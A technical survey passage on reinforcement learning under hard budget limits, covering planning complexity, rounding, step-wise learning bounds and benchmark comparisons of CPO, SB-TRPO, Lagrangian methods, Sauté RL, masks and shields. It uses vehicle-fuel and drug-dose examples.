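For example, on day 2 with 1 unit spent, a long trip delivers 5 loads and day 3 starts with either 2 or 4 units spent, so the trip is worth $5+\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac12\times 0=6$. Waiting is worth 5 and a short trip is worth 4. On day 1, a long trip is worth $5+\tfrac12\times 6+\tfrac12\times 2=9$, compared with 8.5 for waiting and 8 for a short trip.

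If fuel use only had to average 4 units or less, the vehicle could deliver an average of 10 loads. Long trips deliver an average of 2.5 loads per unit of fuel and short trips only 2, so the best plan is to make two long trips on average. One way to do this is to always make a long trip on each of the first two days. In a quarter of cases, both trips need 3 units and the vehicle runs out of fuel on the second day. If it delivers nothing on that trip, the plan actually averages 8.75 loads, fewer than the hard-limited policy delivers.

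McMahan and Zhu also prove that a policy never needs to randomise under a hard limit. Given any policy that randomises, a new policy can pick, at each point, the best of the actions the original might have chosen. The new policy can only reach situations that the original could also have reached, so its worst-case spending is no higher, and its expected reward is at least as high.

Checking that the next action fits the budget is not always enough. Suppose villages depend on a daily delivery, so the vehicle cannot skip a day. A long trip on day 1 fits the tank, but it may leave only 1 unit of fuel for the two remaining trips. The backward pass gives such dead ends a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids every action that might lead to one. Here it makes three short trips and delivers 6 loads. Dead ends cannot occur if every state offers an action that uses none of the budget.

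*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) relies on this condition. It assumes that doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget, so a program can stay within a hard budget by blocking every action that would exceed it. Blocking is not enough for outcomes such as low blood glucose, so the method offers a separate predictive check for those. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses possible dead ends in offline reinforcement learning. It estimates whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely, independently of the policy being learned, and removes actions for which it is not. How well this protects a patient or vehicle depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

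Putting past spending into the state does not by itself create a hard limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also do this, but for limits on a long-run average. Their penalty has a bounded slope, whereas *Saute RL* imposes an infinite penalty once the budget is gone, so in their method a large enough reward can outweigh some overspending. They prove that the total violation over $T$ steps grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. In that total, a saving at one step offsets an excess at another. The limit in the vehicle example is hard because the method bans every action that might break it.

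### The number of possible totals

The enlarged problem is an ordinary one without constraints, so any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve it, but its size makes planning slower. The planning time is of order $HS^2AnD$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the largest number of different costs that one action can have, and $D$ is the largest number of different totals that can occur at any one time. For the vehicle, $D=5$.

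$D$ grows as the costs are measured more finely. With a 100-litre tank and no refuelling, there are at most 101 possible fuel totals if fuel use is recorded in whole litres, and 100,001 if it is recorded in millilitres. A further limit multiplies the count. If the driver may also work at most 10 hours, recorded in quarter hours, the 101 fuel totals and 41 working-time totals give 4,141 combinations.

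McMahan and Zhu prove that $D$ is at most $(H\,2^{k+1})^d$ for $d$ limits and costs of $k$ binary digits. They call the method "fixed-parameter tractable", meaning that for a fixed number of limits, its running time is polynomial in everything except the precision. Even at the fixed precision that computers use, the bound can be very large. With 32 binary digits and 100 steps, it is about 860 billion totals for a single limit, and McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that the amount of computation can be prohibitive.

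### Why hard limits are hard to plan for

Almost certainly, no cleverer method can avoid the table in general. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of scheduling, routing and packing problems, for which nobody has found one. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

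The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, where each item has a value and a weight and the task is to pack the most valuable set that fits in a bag of fixed capacity. In the corresponding decision process, the items arrive one at a time. Taking an item gives a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, leaving it gives neither, and the budget is the bag's capacity. A policy that stays within budget therefore selects a set of items that fits, so a fast method for finding the best policy would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. Allowing randomised policies does not make the problem easier, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

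A truck can carry 4 tonnes, and there are three crates to choose from. One weighs 3 tonnes and has a value of 5, and the other two each weigh 2 tonnes and have a value of 3. The heavy crate has the best value per tonne, but it leaves no room for another, so the best load is the two lighter crates, with a value of 6. If the limit applied only to the average load, one could always take the heavy crate and toss a coin to decide whether to add a lighter one. The mean load would be exactly 4 tonnes and the mean value 6.5, but the truck would be a tonne overweight half the time. The coin toss has the same effect on the averages as loading half a crate. The problem is easy when items can be split, but a hard limit does not allow this.

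The vehicle example is easy despite this hardness result because the difficulty lies in problems with very many distinct totals. If all the weights are whole numbers, a table needs at most one row for each whole number up to the capacity. But a 40-digit capacity, which fits on one line of a page, could need about $10^{40}$ rows.

Linear programming, which handles average limits easily, does not help either, because the best value under a hard limit can jump when the budget barely changes. Suppose the vehicle starts with 3.9 units of fuel instead of 4. If a long first trip uses little fuel, 2.9 units remain, not quite enough to guarantee another long trip. If it uses a lot, too little remains for even a short one. The best average drops from 9 loads to 7. Under an average limit, the same change lowers it only from 10 to 9.75.

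With two hard limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both can be NP-hard. Suppose a dispatcher has to load pallets of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 tonnes onto two trucks that can carry 15 tonnes each. The pallets weigh 30 tonnes together, so any feasible plan must fill both trucks exactly. Loading the pallets in that order, each onto the emptier truck, puts 13 tonnes on each and leaves a 4-tonne pallet that fits on neither. The only plan that works puts the 8- and 7-tonne pallets on one truck and the rest on the other. In general this is the NP-hard Partition problem, which asks whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

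McMahan and Zhu conclude that, with two or more limits, no efficient method can guarantee any approximation to the best value while respecting every budget exactly, unless all NP-hard problems of this type have efficient solutions. A policy with a guarantee on its value must still be feasible, and finding a feasible policy is already hard.

The loading example depends on the requirement that every pallet go on a truck. If the dispatcher may leave pallets behind, an empty truck is feasible, and only finding the best load is hard. The problem is easier in the same way for a program that can always choose a dose of zero, at least where its limits concern only the drug.

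### Rounding the costs

To keep the table small, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$. The error at each step is less than $\ell$, so over $H$ steps the true total exceeds the recorded one by at most $H\ell$. With $\ell=\varepsilon/H$, a policy that keeps the recorded total within $B$ keeps the true total within $B+\varepsilon$. Because costs are rounded down, the method never rejects a policy whose true total stays within $B$. The policy it finds is therefore at least as good as the best policy that respects this limit, and any extra reward comes from exceeding $B$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

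When the budget is a drug dose, deciding whether an overspend is small requires medical judgment. For example, the lifetime limit for doxorubicin is 550 mg/m². For a course of up to eight doses of 75 mg/m² and a tolerance of 55 mg/m², the rounding unit is $55/8=6.875$, and each dose is recorded as 68.75, the nearest multiple below 75. Eight recorded doses add up to exactly 550, so a policy that counts every dose as a benefit would give all eight. The patient would actually receive 600 mg/m², which is within the tolerance but over the lifetime limit.

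To respect the limit exactly, one can run the same method with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$, so that the tolerance absorbs the error. With a budget of 495, the method gives seven doses, the best that the limit allows, and records their total as 481.25 when it is really 525. For the vehicle, however, a tolerance of 0.3 gives a unit of 0.1 and a budget of 3.7, which reduces the average from 9 loads to 7 even though all fuel amounts are whole numbers and rounding causes no error. The policy is guaranteed only to be as good as the best one for the smaller budget, and McMahan and Zhu state that this can be much worse than the best one for the original budget.

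The running time grows polynomially with the horizon and with $1/\varepsilon$, provided that the number of limits is fixed and no single cost is enormously larger than the budget. If costs are never negative, the last condition doesn't restrict the result, because an action that costs more than the whole budget is already forbidden. Refuelling, however, is a negative cost, so a huge cost can follow a huge saving. McMahan and Zhu prove that without some bound on the costs, even the version that allows a small overspend is NP-hard.

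The same approach works with separate upper and lower bounds on the running total at each step. The lower bound can stop a vehicle from taking on more fuel than its tank holds, and a lower bound on deliveries could enforce a minimum supply.

### Experiments with the exact and approximate methods

McMahan and Zhu tested their methods on random knapsack problems, with the value and weight of each item drawn between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute at a horizon of 15, where the items can produce up to $2^{15}=32{,}768$ different totals. The rounded version, allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, solved problems with a horizon of 100 in about 2 seconds, and its running time grew roughly with the cube of the horizon. With an allowed excess of 100%, it took at most 0.0008 seconds but could use up to twice the budget.

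These times show how fast the table grows but don't measure the quality of the policies. The long runs had 100 items weighing less than 1 each and a budget of 100, so taking every item was always allowed. The same is true of the exact run, which had 15 items and a budget of 15.

In other tests, the budgets did restrict the choice. On horizons up to 16, where the exact answer was available, the rounded version matched its value. The version with the smaller budget achieved the best value in nearly every trial on horizons up to 14. For horizons up to 50, with budgets of 0.1 and 10, McMahan and Zhu compared the two approximate versions. The value of the best safe policy must lie between theirs, because the version that may overspend is worth at least as much as that policy and the version with the smaller budget at most as much. The two values were close even in the worst of ten trials at each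 horizon.

These results are encouraging, but weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 are probably easier to handle than real ones. McMahan and Zhu expect their approximate methods to do well when costs are spread evenly like this, but costs can also be uneven, as when a single detour uses most of the tank. None of these tests included randomness during a run, a changing state or more than one limit.

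### Combining different kinds of limit

A hospital might want a hard limit on each patient's dose together with an average limit on spending. The running total is not enough for this. Whether a policy meets an average limit depends on every branch the future might take, including those that do not happen. McMahan, in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, handles the branches by giving each its own allowance. With an allowance of $b$ for the expected cost from now on, the policy chooses an action $a$ and an allowance $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$, such that

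$$c_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

In the vehicle example with an average limit of 4, a long trip on day 1 uses 2 units on average and leaves an average of 2 for later. The policy could allow 2 more units whatever the trip used, or 4 more if it used little and none if it used a lot. A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget, and the policy can divide that probability among outcomes in the same way. A hard limit applies to the largest amount used on any possible branch instead of the average, so the policy cannot allow more on one branch in exchange for less on another.

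Choosing the allowances is a kind of knapsack problem, since a larger allowance for a next state brings more reward from that state. McMahan's algorithm goes through the possible next states one by one, rounding at each step. It finds a policy that is at least as good as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint, this loosens both the probability and the budget. The algorithm was the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee for chance constraints and for mixtures of constraint types.

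The algorithm assumes a known model, a finite number of states, costs that are not too large and a fixed number of limits. If the number of limits can grow with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds them only slightly is NP-hard. McMahan extends the method to continuous states, such as a glucose level, if rewards, costs and transitions change smoothly with the state. The policy may then also fall short of the best value by $\varepsilon$, and a hard limit requires a finer grid as the smallest transition probability shrinks.

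The running time is polynomial, but its bound grows quickly. For a single limit, it grows with the seventh power of the horizon and the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 128. A second limit raises these powers to 13 and 10. In the only experiment, which used knapsack problems, a textbook method always stayed within budget. The algorithm was faster and almost always stayed within budget. A version that learned its allowances instead of calculating them was faster still, but it broke the limit most often.

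With only one limit, a policy may not need to exceed it at all. McMahan cites his earlier algorithm for deterministic policies, which gets as close as desired to the best value in polynomial time but cannot handle a second constraint or a chance constraint.

### Several decision-makers with separate budgets

Relief operations usually involve more than one vehicle. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) studies several decision-makers, each with its own rewards and its own anytime budget. The aim is to find an equilibrium, a joint policy that keeps everyone within budget and from which nobody can gain by switching to another policy that also keeps everyone within budget.

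With several participants, each one's safe actions depend on what the others do. Suppose two trucks have 2 units of fuel each and share a narrow bridge. A truck that crosses alone uses 1 unit, but if both cross at once, they queue and use 3 each. Either truck may cross, but not both at once, so a separate list of permitted actions for each truck cannot express the limit. McMahan proves that deciding whether any feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard, even for two players with directly opposed interests, one state and no randomness.

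The algorithm builds a tree of joint actions and outcomes. A joint action is safe if every outcome leads to a safe position, and a position is safe if it has at least one safe joint action. The algorithm removes unsafe joint actions and positions, then works backwards through the tree, solving a linear program at each remaining position. It finds equilibria in which a common signal, such as a dispatcher's instruction, coordinates the participants. The algorithm is efficient, but it does not cover the harder case in which each participant decides independently.

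The exact version runs in polynomial time if the costs have few digits and the number of participants is fixed. A rounded version lets each participant exceed its budget by up to $\varepsilon$. It works only if costs are not vastly larger than the budgets and the participants' random costs are independent once their actions are known. Bad weather that slows every truck at once would break the independence assumption, unless the weather is part of the state.

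### Learning under step-wise limits

The results so far mostly concern planning with a known model. McMahan and Zhu show that ordinary learning algorithms can also solve the enlarged problem when the model is unknown, and that the number of episodes they need grows in proportion to $D$. But a learner that does not yet know how much of the budget an action uses cannot tell whether the action will exceed it. McMahan and Zhu leave learning without violations as an open question.

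*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) accepts some violations during learning and bounds their size. It caps the mean cost of the action at each step at $\tau$, which is weaker than the step-wise limit on actual costs. For example, a cap of 2 units of fuel per day would permit the vehicle's long trip, which uses 2 on average, although half of all long trips use 3. As in the planning methods, an action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to also offers a safe action.

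Their algorithm starts by treating every action as possibly safe. After each episode it calculates a low but plausible estimate of each action's mean cost, and rules an action out once even this estimate is above the cap, or once the action has led to a state where nothing safe remains. Among the other actions it chooses optimistically, giving extra credit to those it has seldom tried. With high probability, the total excess over $K$ episodes satisfies

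$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\max\big(c_t(s_t^k,a_t^k)-\tau,\,0\big)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2,$$

where $c_t(s,a)$ is a mean cost between 0 and 1, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Cheap steps cannot offset expensive ones in this sum. When the first term dominates, four times as many episodes double the bound, so the bound on the excess per episode halves. If every action with a mean cost over the cap exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only logarithmically, or as a power of a logarithm, with the number of episodes.

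The regret, measured against the best safe policy, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH\min(W,\,K\sigma^2)}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min(K,\,I)}+S^2AH^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy, and $W$ is the variance that the learner encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. $I$ measures how hard the unsafe actions are to identify. A limit can make learning easier by removing risky branches, which lowers $\sigma^2$. If safe policies always produce the same total reward, the first term disappears, and what remains comes only from finding out what is safe.

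The number of trials needed can be very large. An action whose mean cost is 0.1 above the cap contributes $1/0.1^2=100$ to $I$, and one that is 0.01 above contributes 10,000. An action that is itself within the cap, but that once in 1,000 times leads to a state whose only action is 0.1 above the cap, contributes $1{,}000\times 100=100{,}000$. Zuo and colleagues prove that, in some problems, any reliable method needs about this many trials to rule such an action out. For a drug with a rare and serious side effect, each trial would mean treating a patient.

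The only safety assumption the algorithm needs is that some safe policy exists from the starting state. It may not know which policy is safe, so it cannot avoid violations altogether. If one of two unlabelled vials is harmless and the other is fatal, a learner that has to use one, and has no other information, will choose the fatal vial in one of the two possible arrangements, whatever rule it follows. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the fundamental obstacle to safe exploration is that, without some further assumption, a learner can discover which actions are catastrophic only by trying them. The learner also cannot always stop just before something goes wrong, so *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy used during learning, not just the final one, to be safe indefinitely.

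Methods that avoid violations start from something already known to be safe. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), one existing method needs a known safe action in every state, while another, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023), needs a known set of states and actions within which every transition is safe. The second method handles unsafe states as well as unsafe actions when transitions are random, but it also requires advance knowledge of which states can follow each action. The guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty, and they rely on a regular relationship between actions and costs, so that observations of safe actions provide information about similar untried ones. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a known safe policy when uncertainty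 about the model makes the learner's own actions look unsafe. This may interrupt harmless actions, particularly early on.

A learner can stay safe by repeating a known safe action, but it then learns nothing about the alternatives. *Learning When Not to Learn* identifies two further assumptions that methods with a safe fallback generally make. They assume that the violation at any one step has a known maximum and that the fallback is within the limit by a known margin. Suppose the limit is 10 units of toxicity, the standard treatment causes 6 and no treatment can cause more than 20. A learner can then try an unknown treatment with probability 2/7 and otherwise give the standard one, because $\tfrac27\times 20+\tfrac57\times 6=10$. The expected toxicity stays within the limit, but a patient who gets the unknown treatment may still suffer 20 units, so this calculation cannot support a hard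 limit.

A relief vehicle usually has an obvious safe action, which is to wait at the depot. But going without insulin is dangerous for a person with type 1 diabetes, so a dosing program would need an established regimen to fall back on and evidence that the regimen is safe for that patient.

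## Benchmark tests of training methods and action filters

The exact methods for hard limits need a table of states and running totals, which would be impossibly large for a robot with dozens of sensor readings. Practical programs instead use a neural network as the policy, which takes the readings and outputs a probability for each action. Training repeatedly runs the policy, estimates how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost, and makes the changes that look best. These estimates are noisy and the network never becomes exactly optimal, so a proof about the best policy does not necessarily apply to the trained one.

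### Lagrangian methods

Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of a run. A Lagrangian method alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-B\big)$$

with the weight $\lambda$ fixed, and then adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\hat J_c-B)\},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the measured average cost and $\rho$ is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a price of violation that the program learns. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, two common versions, build this price into standard training algorithms that limit how much the policy changes in one update.

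The treatment example shows why the weight $\lambda$ oscillates. The best policy gives everyone the strong course when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and treats nobody when it is above 0.5. With a budget of 10, a step size of 0.01 and a starting weight of 0.45, the average toxicity in the first round is 20, so the weight rises to 0.55. In the next round the toxicity is 0 and the weight falls back to 0.45. The program therefore keeps alternating between giving everyone the strong course and treating nobody.

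A neural network changes more gradually, but that adds a delay. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is falling quickly, so the weight is too high by the time the cost reaches the budget. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced this overshoot in 2020 with PID control, a standard engineering technique. Their weight also depends on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances to the cost and compensating for them. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports a steadier weight and faster progress to the safety threshold with an extra damping term.

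With a steadier weight, the constraint still applies only to the average cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found that PID updates made training more stable but the final policies performed much like those from ordinary Lagrangian training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead constrains the expected cost in each state. A second network sets a separate weight for each state, so a low expected cost in one cannot offset a high one in another.

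When the budget is zero, the weight can only rise, because the measured cost can never be below zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the starting weight. The policy may stay unsafe if that weight is too small, or overcautious if it is too large.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and SB-TRPO

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the limit into each update instead of setting a price. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it moves to the solution of

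$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le B,\quad D(\pi_k,\pi)\le\delta,$$

where $D$ measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. The second condition defines a "trust region", within which data from the current policy still predict the new policy's reward and cost fairly well. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which cuts the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward. Exact updates would keep the average cost within budget once it got there. Real updates use approximations and sampled data, so they can overshoot.

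With a budget of zero, the recovery step can lead to a useless policy. Suppose a truck can reach a village only through a junction where one turn is safe and the other is dangerous. An untrained policy drives to the junction in 10% of runs and sometimes takes the dangerous turn. It could become safe by learning to take the safe turn or by avoiding the junction. Wagner and colleagues prove, for a problem of this form, that CPO never increases how often the policy visits the junction, because each visit still carries some risk. The policy therefore never earns more than a tenth of the best safe reward.

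Their own method, SB-TRPO, demands only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest expected cost within the trust region, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big).$$

For example, if the cost is 20 and one update could lower it to 12, a $\beta$ of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 14. The program can use the rest of the permitted change to raise the reward. Setting $\beta=1$ gives CPO. In practice, SB-TRPO calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them. If the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 8, the cost step needs a weight of 0.8 to achieve the required reduction of 6.

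Wagner and colleagues prove that with exact updates in a finite problem, the expected cost converges to its minimum and the reward converges to the best value that any minimum-cost policy achieves. However, the cost may never reach that minimum, because the trust region prevents an update from reducing the probability of an action to zero if the current policy sometimes takes it. A policy that starts with some chance of taking an unsafe action therefore still has some chance of taking it after any finite number of updates.

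### Tests with a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ji and colleagues extended in 2023 from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. In five of the seven tasks, a small wheeled or sliding robot circles an area, pushes a box or drives to a goal without touching hazards or leaving the safe area. In the other two, a hopping or swimming robot has to stay below a speed limit. They trained each method for 20 million steps, with five random starting networks per task. The ten methods compared had a cost limit of zero. The limit applies to the average cost, but because costs are never negative, only a policy that never takes an unsafe step can satisfy it.

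The table gives the share of episodes with no unsafe steps and its standard deviation across the five training runs. "Safe reward" is the mean reward when episodes with any unsafe step count as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | Safe reward | CPO: safe episodes | Safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: safe episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99 ± 1% | 7.5 | 99 ± 3% | 0.96 | 81 ± 26% | 11 |
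| Point Push | 79 ± 8% | 0.33 | 77 ± 19% | −1.2 | 78 ± 16% | −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71 ± 7% | 0.38 | 93 ± 5% | −1.3 | 89 ± 4% | −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68 ± 7% | 1.6 | 86 ± 5% | −1.3 | 79 ± 6% | 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66 ± 8% | 1.4 | 82 ± 9% | −0.73 | 75 ± 7% | 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100 ± 0% | 860 | 100 ± 0% | 880 | 60 ± 50% | 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98 ± 2% | 48 | 99 ± 3% | −3.8 | 33 ± 42% | 1.3 |

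SB-TRPO combines safety and usefulness better than the other two methods on most tasks, but it is often less safe than CPO. CPO earns negative rewards on the Goal tasks because its robots mostly avoid the area where the task takes place. On the Push and Goal tasks, none of the eleven methods completed more than 93% of episodes without an unsafe step. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse feedback, since narrowly missing a hazard is not counted as unsafe, and they recommend adding a safeguard when the policy is in use. They also tried several values of $\beta$ on this benchmark but ran the other methods with default settings, which may favour SB-TRPO somewhat.

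Mean costs make the results look much safer than the share of unsafe episodes does. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a mean cost of 18, which would meet the benchmark's usual limit of 25. But 32% of its episodes were unsafe, so these had an average cost of about 56.

When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, CPO's share of safe episodes on Car Circle fell from 99% to 54%, although its safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On Swimmer Velocity, the share fell from 99% to 0.1%, and CPO earned almost no reward.

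### Tests with an average cost limit of 25

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, penalize each violation by multiplying the reward for that step and all later rewards in the run by $e^{-\kappa c}$, where $c$ is the step's cost. At $\kappa=0.9$, the highest value in their Safety Gymnasium tests, one unsafe step with a cost of 1 reduces these rewards to 41% of their original value, and a second reduces the rewards from that point on to 17%. Their two algorithms based on this method, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, discourage unsafe actions but don't block them, so neither gives a hard guarantee of safety.

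This rule also penalizes large violations and enormous ones almost equally. A total cost of 10 removes 99.99% of the value of later steps, so raising the cost to 10,000 adds almost nothing to the penalty. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the mean cost can grow without bound while their measure of survival stays the same.

The tests used eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with an average cost limit of 25, one million training steps and five training runs per task. The table shows mean costs for four of the tasks, with the larger side of the confidence interval across training runs and the reward in parentheses. Ant and HalfCheetah are walking robots with speed limits. MPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with PID updates, and MPO has no cost limit.

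| Task | AS-SAC | VT-MPO | CPO | MPO-PID | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.4 ± 0.2 (2,779) | 1.3 ± 0.1 (829) | 20.0 ± 5.8 (1,522) | 33.7 ± 5.1 (543) | 254 ± 74 (1,136) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 ± 0.1 (2,608) | 1.6 ± 0.6 (2,021) | 18.2 ± 9.5 (1,163) | 47.9 ± 2.7 (2,498) | 979 ± 0 (8,654) |
| Point Goal | 57.6 ± 8.1 (25.6) | 59.6 ± 7.9 (15.6) | 32.8 ± 5.3 (8.2) | 29.5 ± 13.6 (12.9) | 56.5 ± 9.1 (28.0) |
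| Car Button | 311 ± 170 (0.1) | 303 ± 27 (15.5) | 41.0 ± 6.8 (−0.8) | 61.8 ± 17.2 (0.5) | 250 ± 46 (26.0) |

On the speed-limit tasks, the survival methods kept the mean cost far below the limit. On Point Goal and Car Button, their mean costs were no lower than those of MPO, which does not account for the limit. With three million steps, AS-SAC reduced the mean cost on Point Goal to 23.3 ± 11.4, with a reward of 18.1. On Car Button, it reduced the mean cost to 4.0 ± 9.6, but its reward fell to −1.6.

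Milosevic and colleagues report mean costs but not the share of episodes over the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests networks that adapt to a task from the record of their earlier episodes, shows that methods with similar mean excesses can exceed the limit at different rates. On a version of Ant, A-Lag exceeded the limit in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. Both had a mean excess of about 2.2 across all episodes because A-Lag's overruns were about twice as large, averaging 12 compared with 6. For a drug that causes serious harm above a certain threshold, either method could be more dangerous, depending on the threshold.

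### Sauté RL

Sauté RL keeps the ordinary training algorithm and changes the problem. It adds the remaining budget $\eta_t$ to what the policy observes and replaces the reward once the budget is overspent:

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the remaining budget is at least }0,\\ -n & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

If $n$ were infinite, any chance of overspending would make the expected reward minus infinity. A policy with a finite expected reward would therefore stay within budget with probability one, and the best such policy would also solve the original problem with an almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues prove this guarantee for an infinite penalty and an exactly optimal policy, but in training the penalty is finite and the policy is not exactly optimal.

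With a finite penalty, risking an overrun can still be worthwhile if it is rare enough. For example, suppose the relief vehicle has 2 units of fuel on its last day, and a short trip is certain to deliver 2 loads. A long trip delivers 5 loads and uses 1 unit of fuel in 999 cases out of 1,000, but otherwise needs 3 units and incurs the penalty $n$. The long trip's expected value is $0.999\times 5-0.001n$, which exceeds the short trip's value of 2 for any $n$ below 2,995. If the overrun were even rarer, the penalty would have to be larger to make the short trip the better choice.

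Raising the penalty does not help if training never encounters an overrun, and a training run with 1,000 such trips has a 37% chance of containing none. Very large penalties can also disrupt training. On a double-pendulum task with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues found fewer outlying runs with high costs as they raised the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100, but more at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the task's ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1.

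Sauté still worked well in tests. On a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, each algorithm produced five policies, and each policy was tested on 100 runs. No runs exceeded the budget with Sauté versions of three standard algorithms, but some did with Lagrangian methods and CPO. Zero overruns in 500 runs is still compatible with a true overrun rate of about 0.6%. On harder Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget, though far fewer than with TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

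Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets between 5 and 100 and tested it at 40 and 80. It kept to the limit better than a policy trained only on a budget of 60. The same approach could suit doxorubicin treatment, because some patients have already used part of their lifetime dose limit.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, deals with budget overruns during training. Its method starts with a strict budget, gradually loosens it towards the real one, and tightens it again if costs run too high. This reduced violations during training but cannot rule them out.

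### Action masks and projections

Training can make a forbidden action unlikely, but a mask rules it out. If $A(s,\eta)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$ with remaining budget $\eta$, the program sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,\eta)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\eta)}{\sum_{a'\in A(s,\eta)}\pi(a'\mid s,\eta)}\quad\text{for }a\in A(s,\eta).$$

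This enforces a hard limit even if the network has learned poorly, as long as the set of permitted actions is correct and never empty. *Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that every combination of state and budget inside its feasible region has at least one permitted action, but the program has to estimate that region from data.

Projection does the same for actions that are continuous quantities. It replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one:

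$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a'\in A(s,\eta)}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2.$$

With a single drug, this caps the dose. With two drugs and a combined limit of 10 units, a proposal of 8 units of the first and 4 of the second becomes 7 and 3. The nearest permitted treatment is not necessarily the best, and measuring one drug in different units would change which treatment is nearest. Some training methods, such as projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), project the policy instead of the action and limit only the average cost.

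### Shields and a threshold based on the remaining budget

A shield is a separate check on each action a policy proposes, made before the action is carried out. It predicts the action's consequences, allows the action if it passes a safety test, and otherwise substitutes a fallback. The policy can be any program, including one trained without the shield. The weak points are the prediction and the fallback. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model and can take a lot of computation.

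*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that divides the remaining budget by the remaining time. With $T$ steps in total, an action at step $t$ passes only if its predicted cost is at most

$$\tau_t=\frac{\eta_t}{T-t+1}\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. No permitted action can cost more than the remaining budget, so the total stays within budget as long as the predictions are right and a permitted fallback always exists.

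If $g_t$ stays the same, the threshold cannot fall while the shield is working, because an action that uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget leaves at least as large a share for every later step. The threshold tightens only if traffic conditions worsen or an action uses more of the budget than predicted, although the paper presents it as tightening as the budget is used up.

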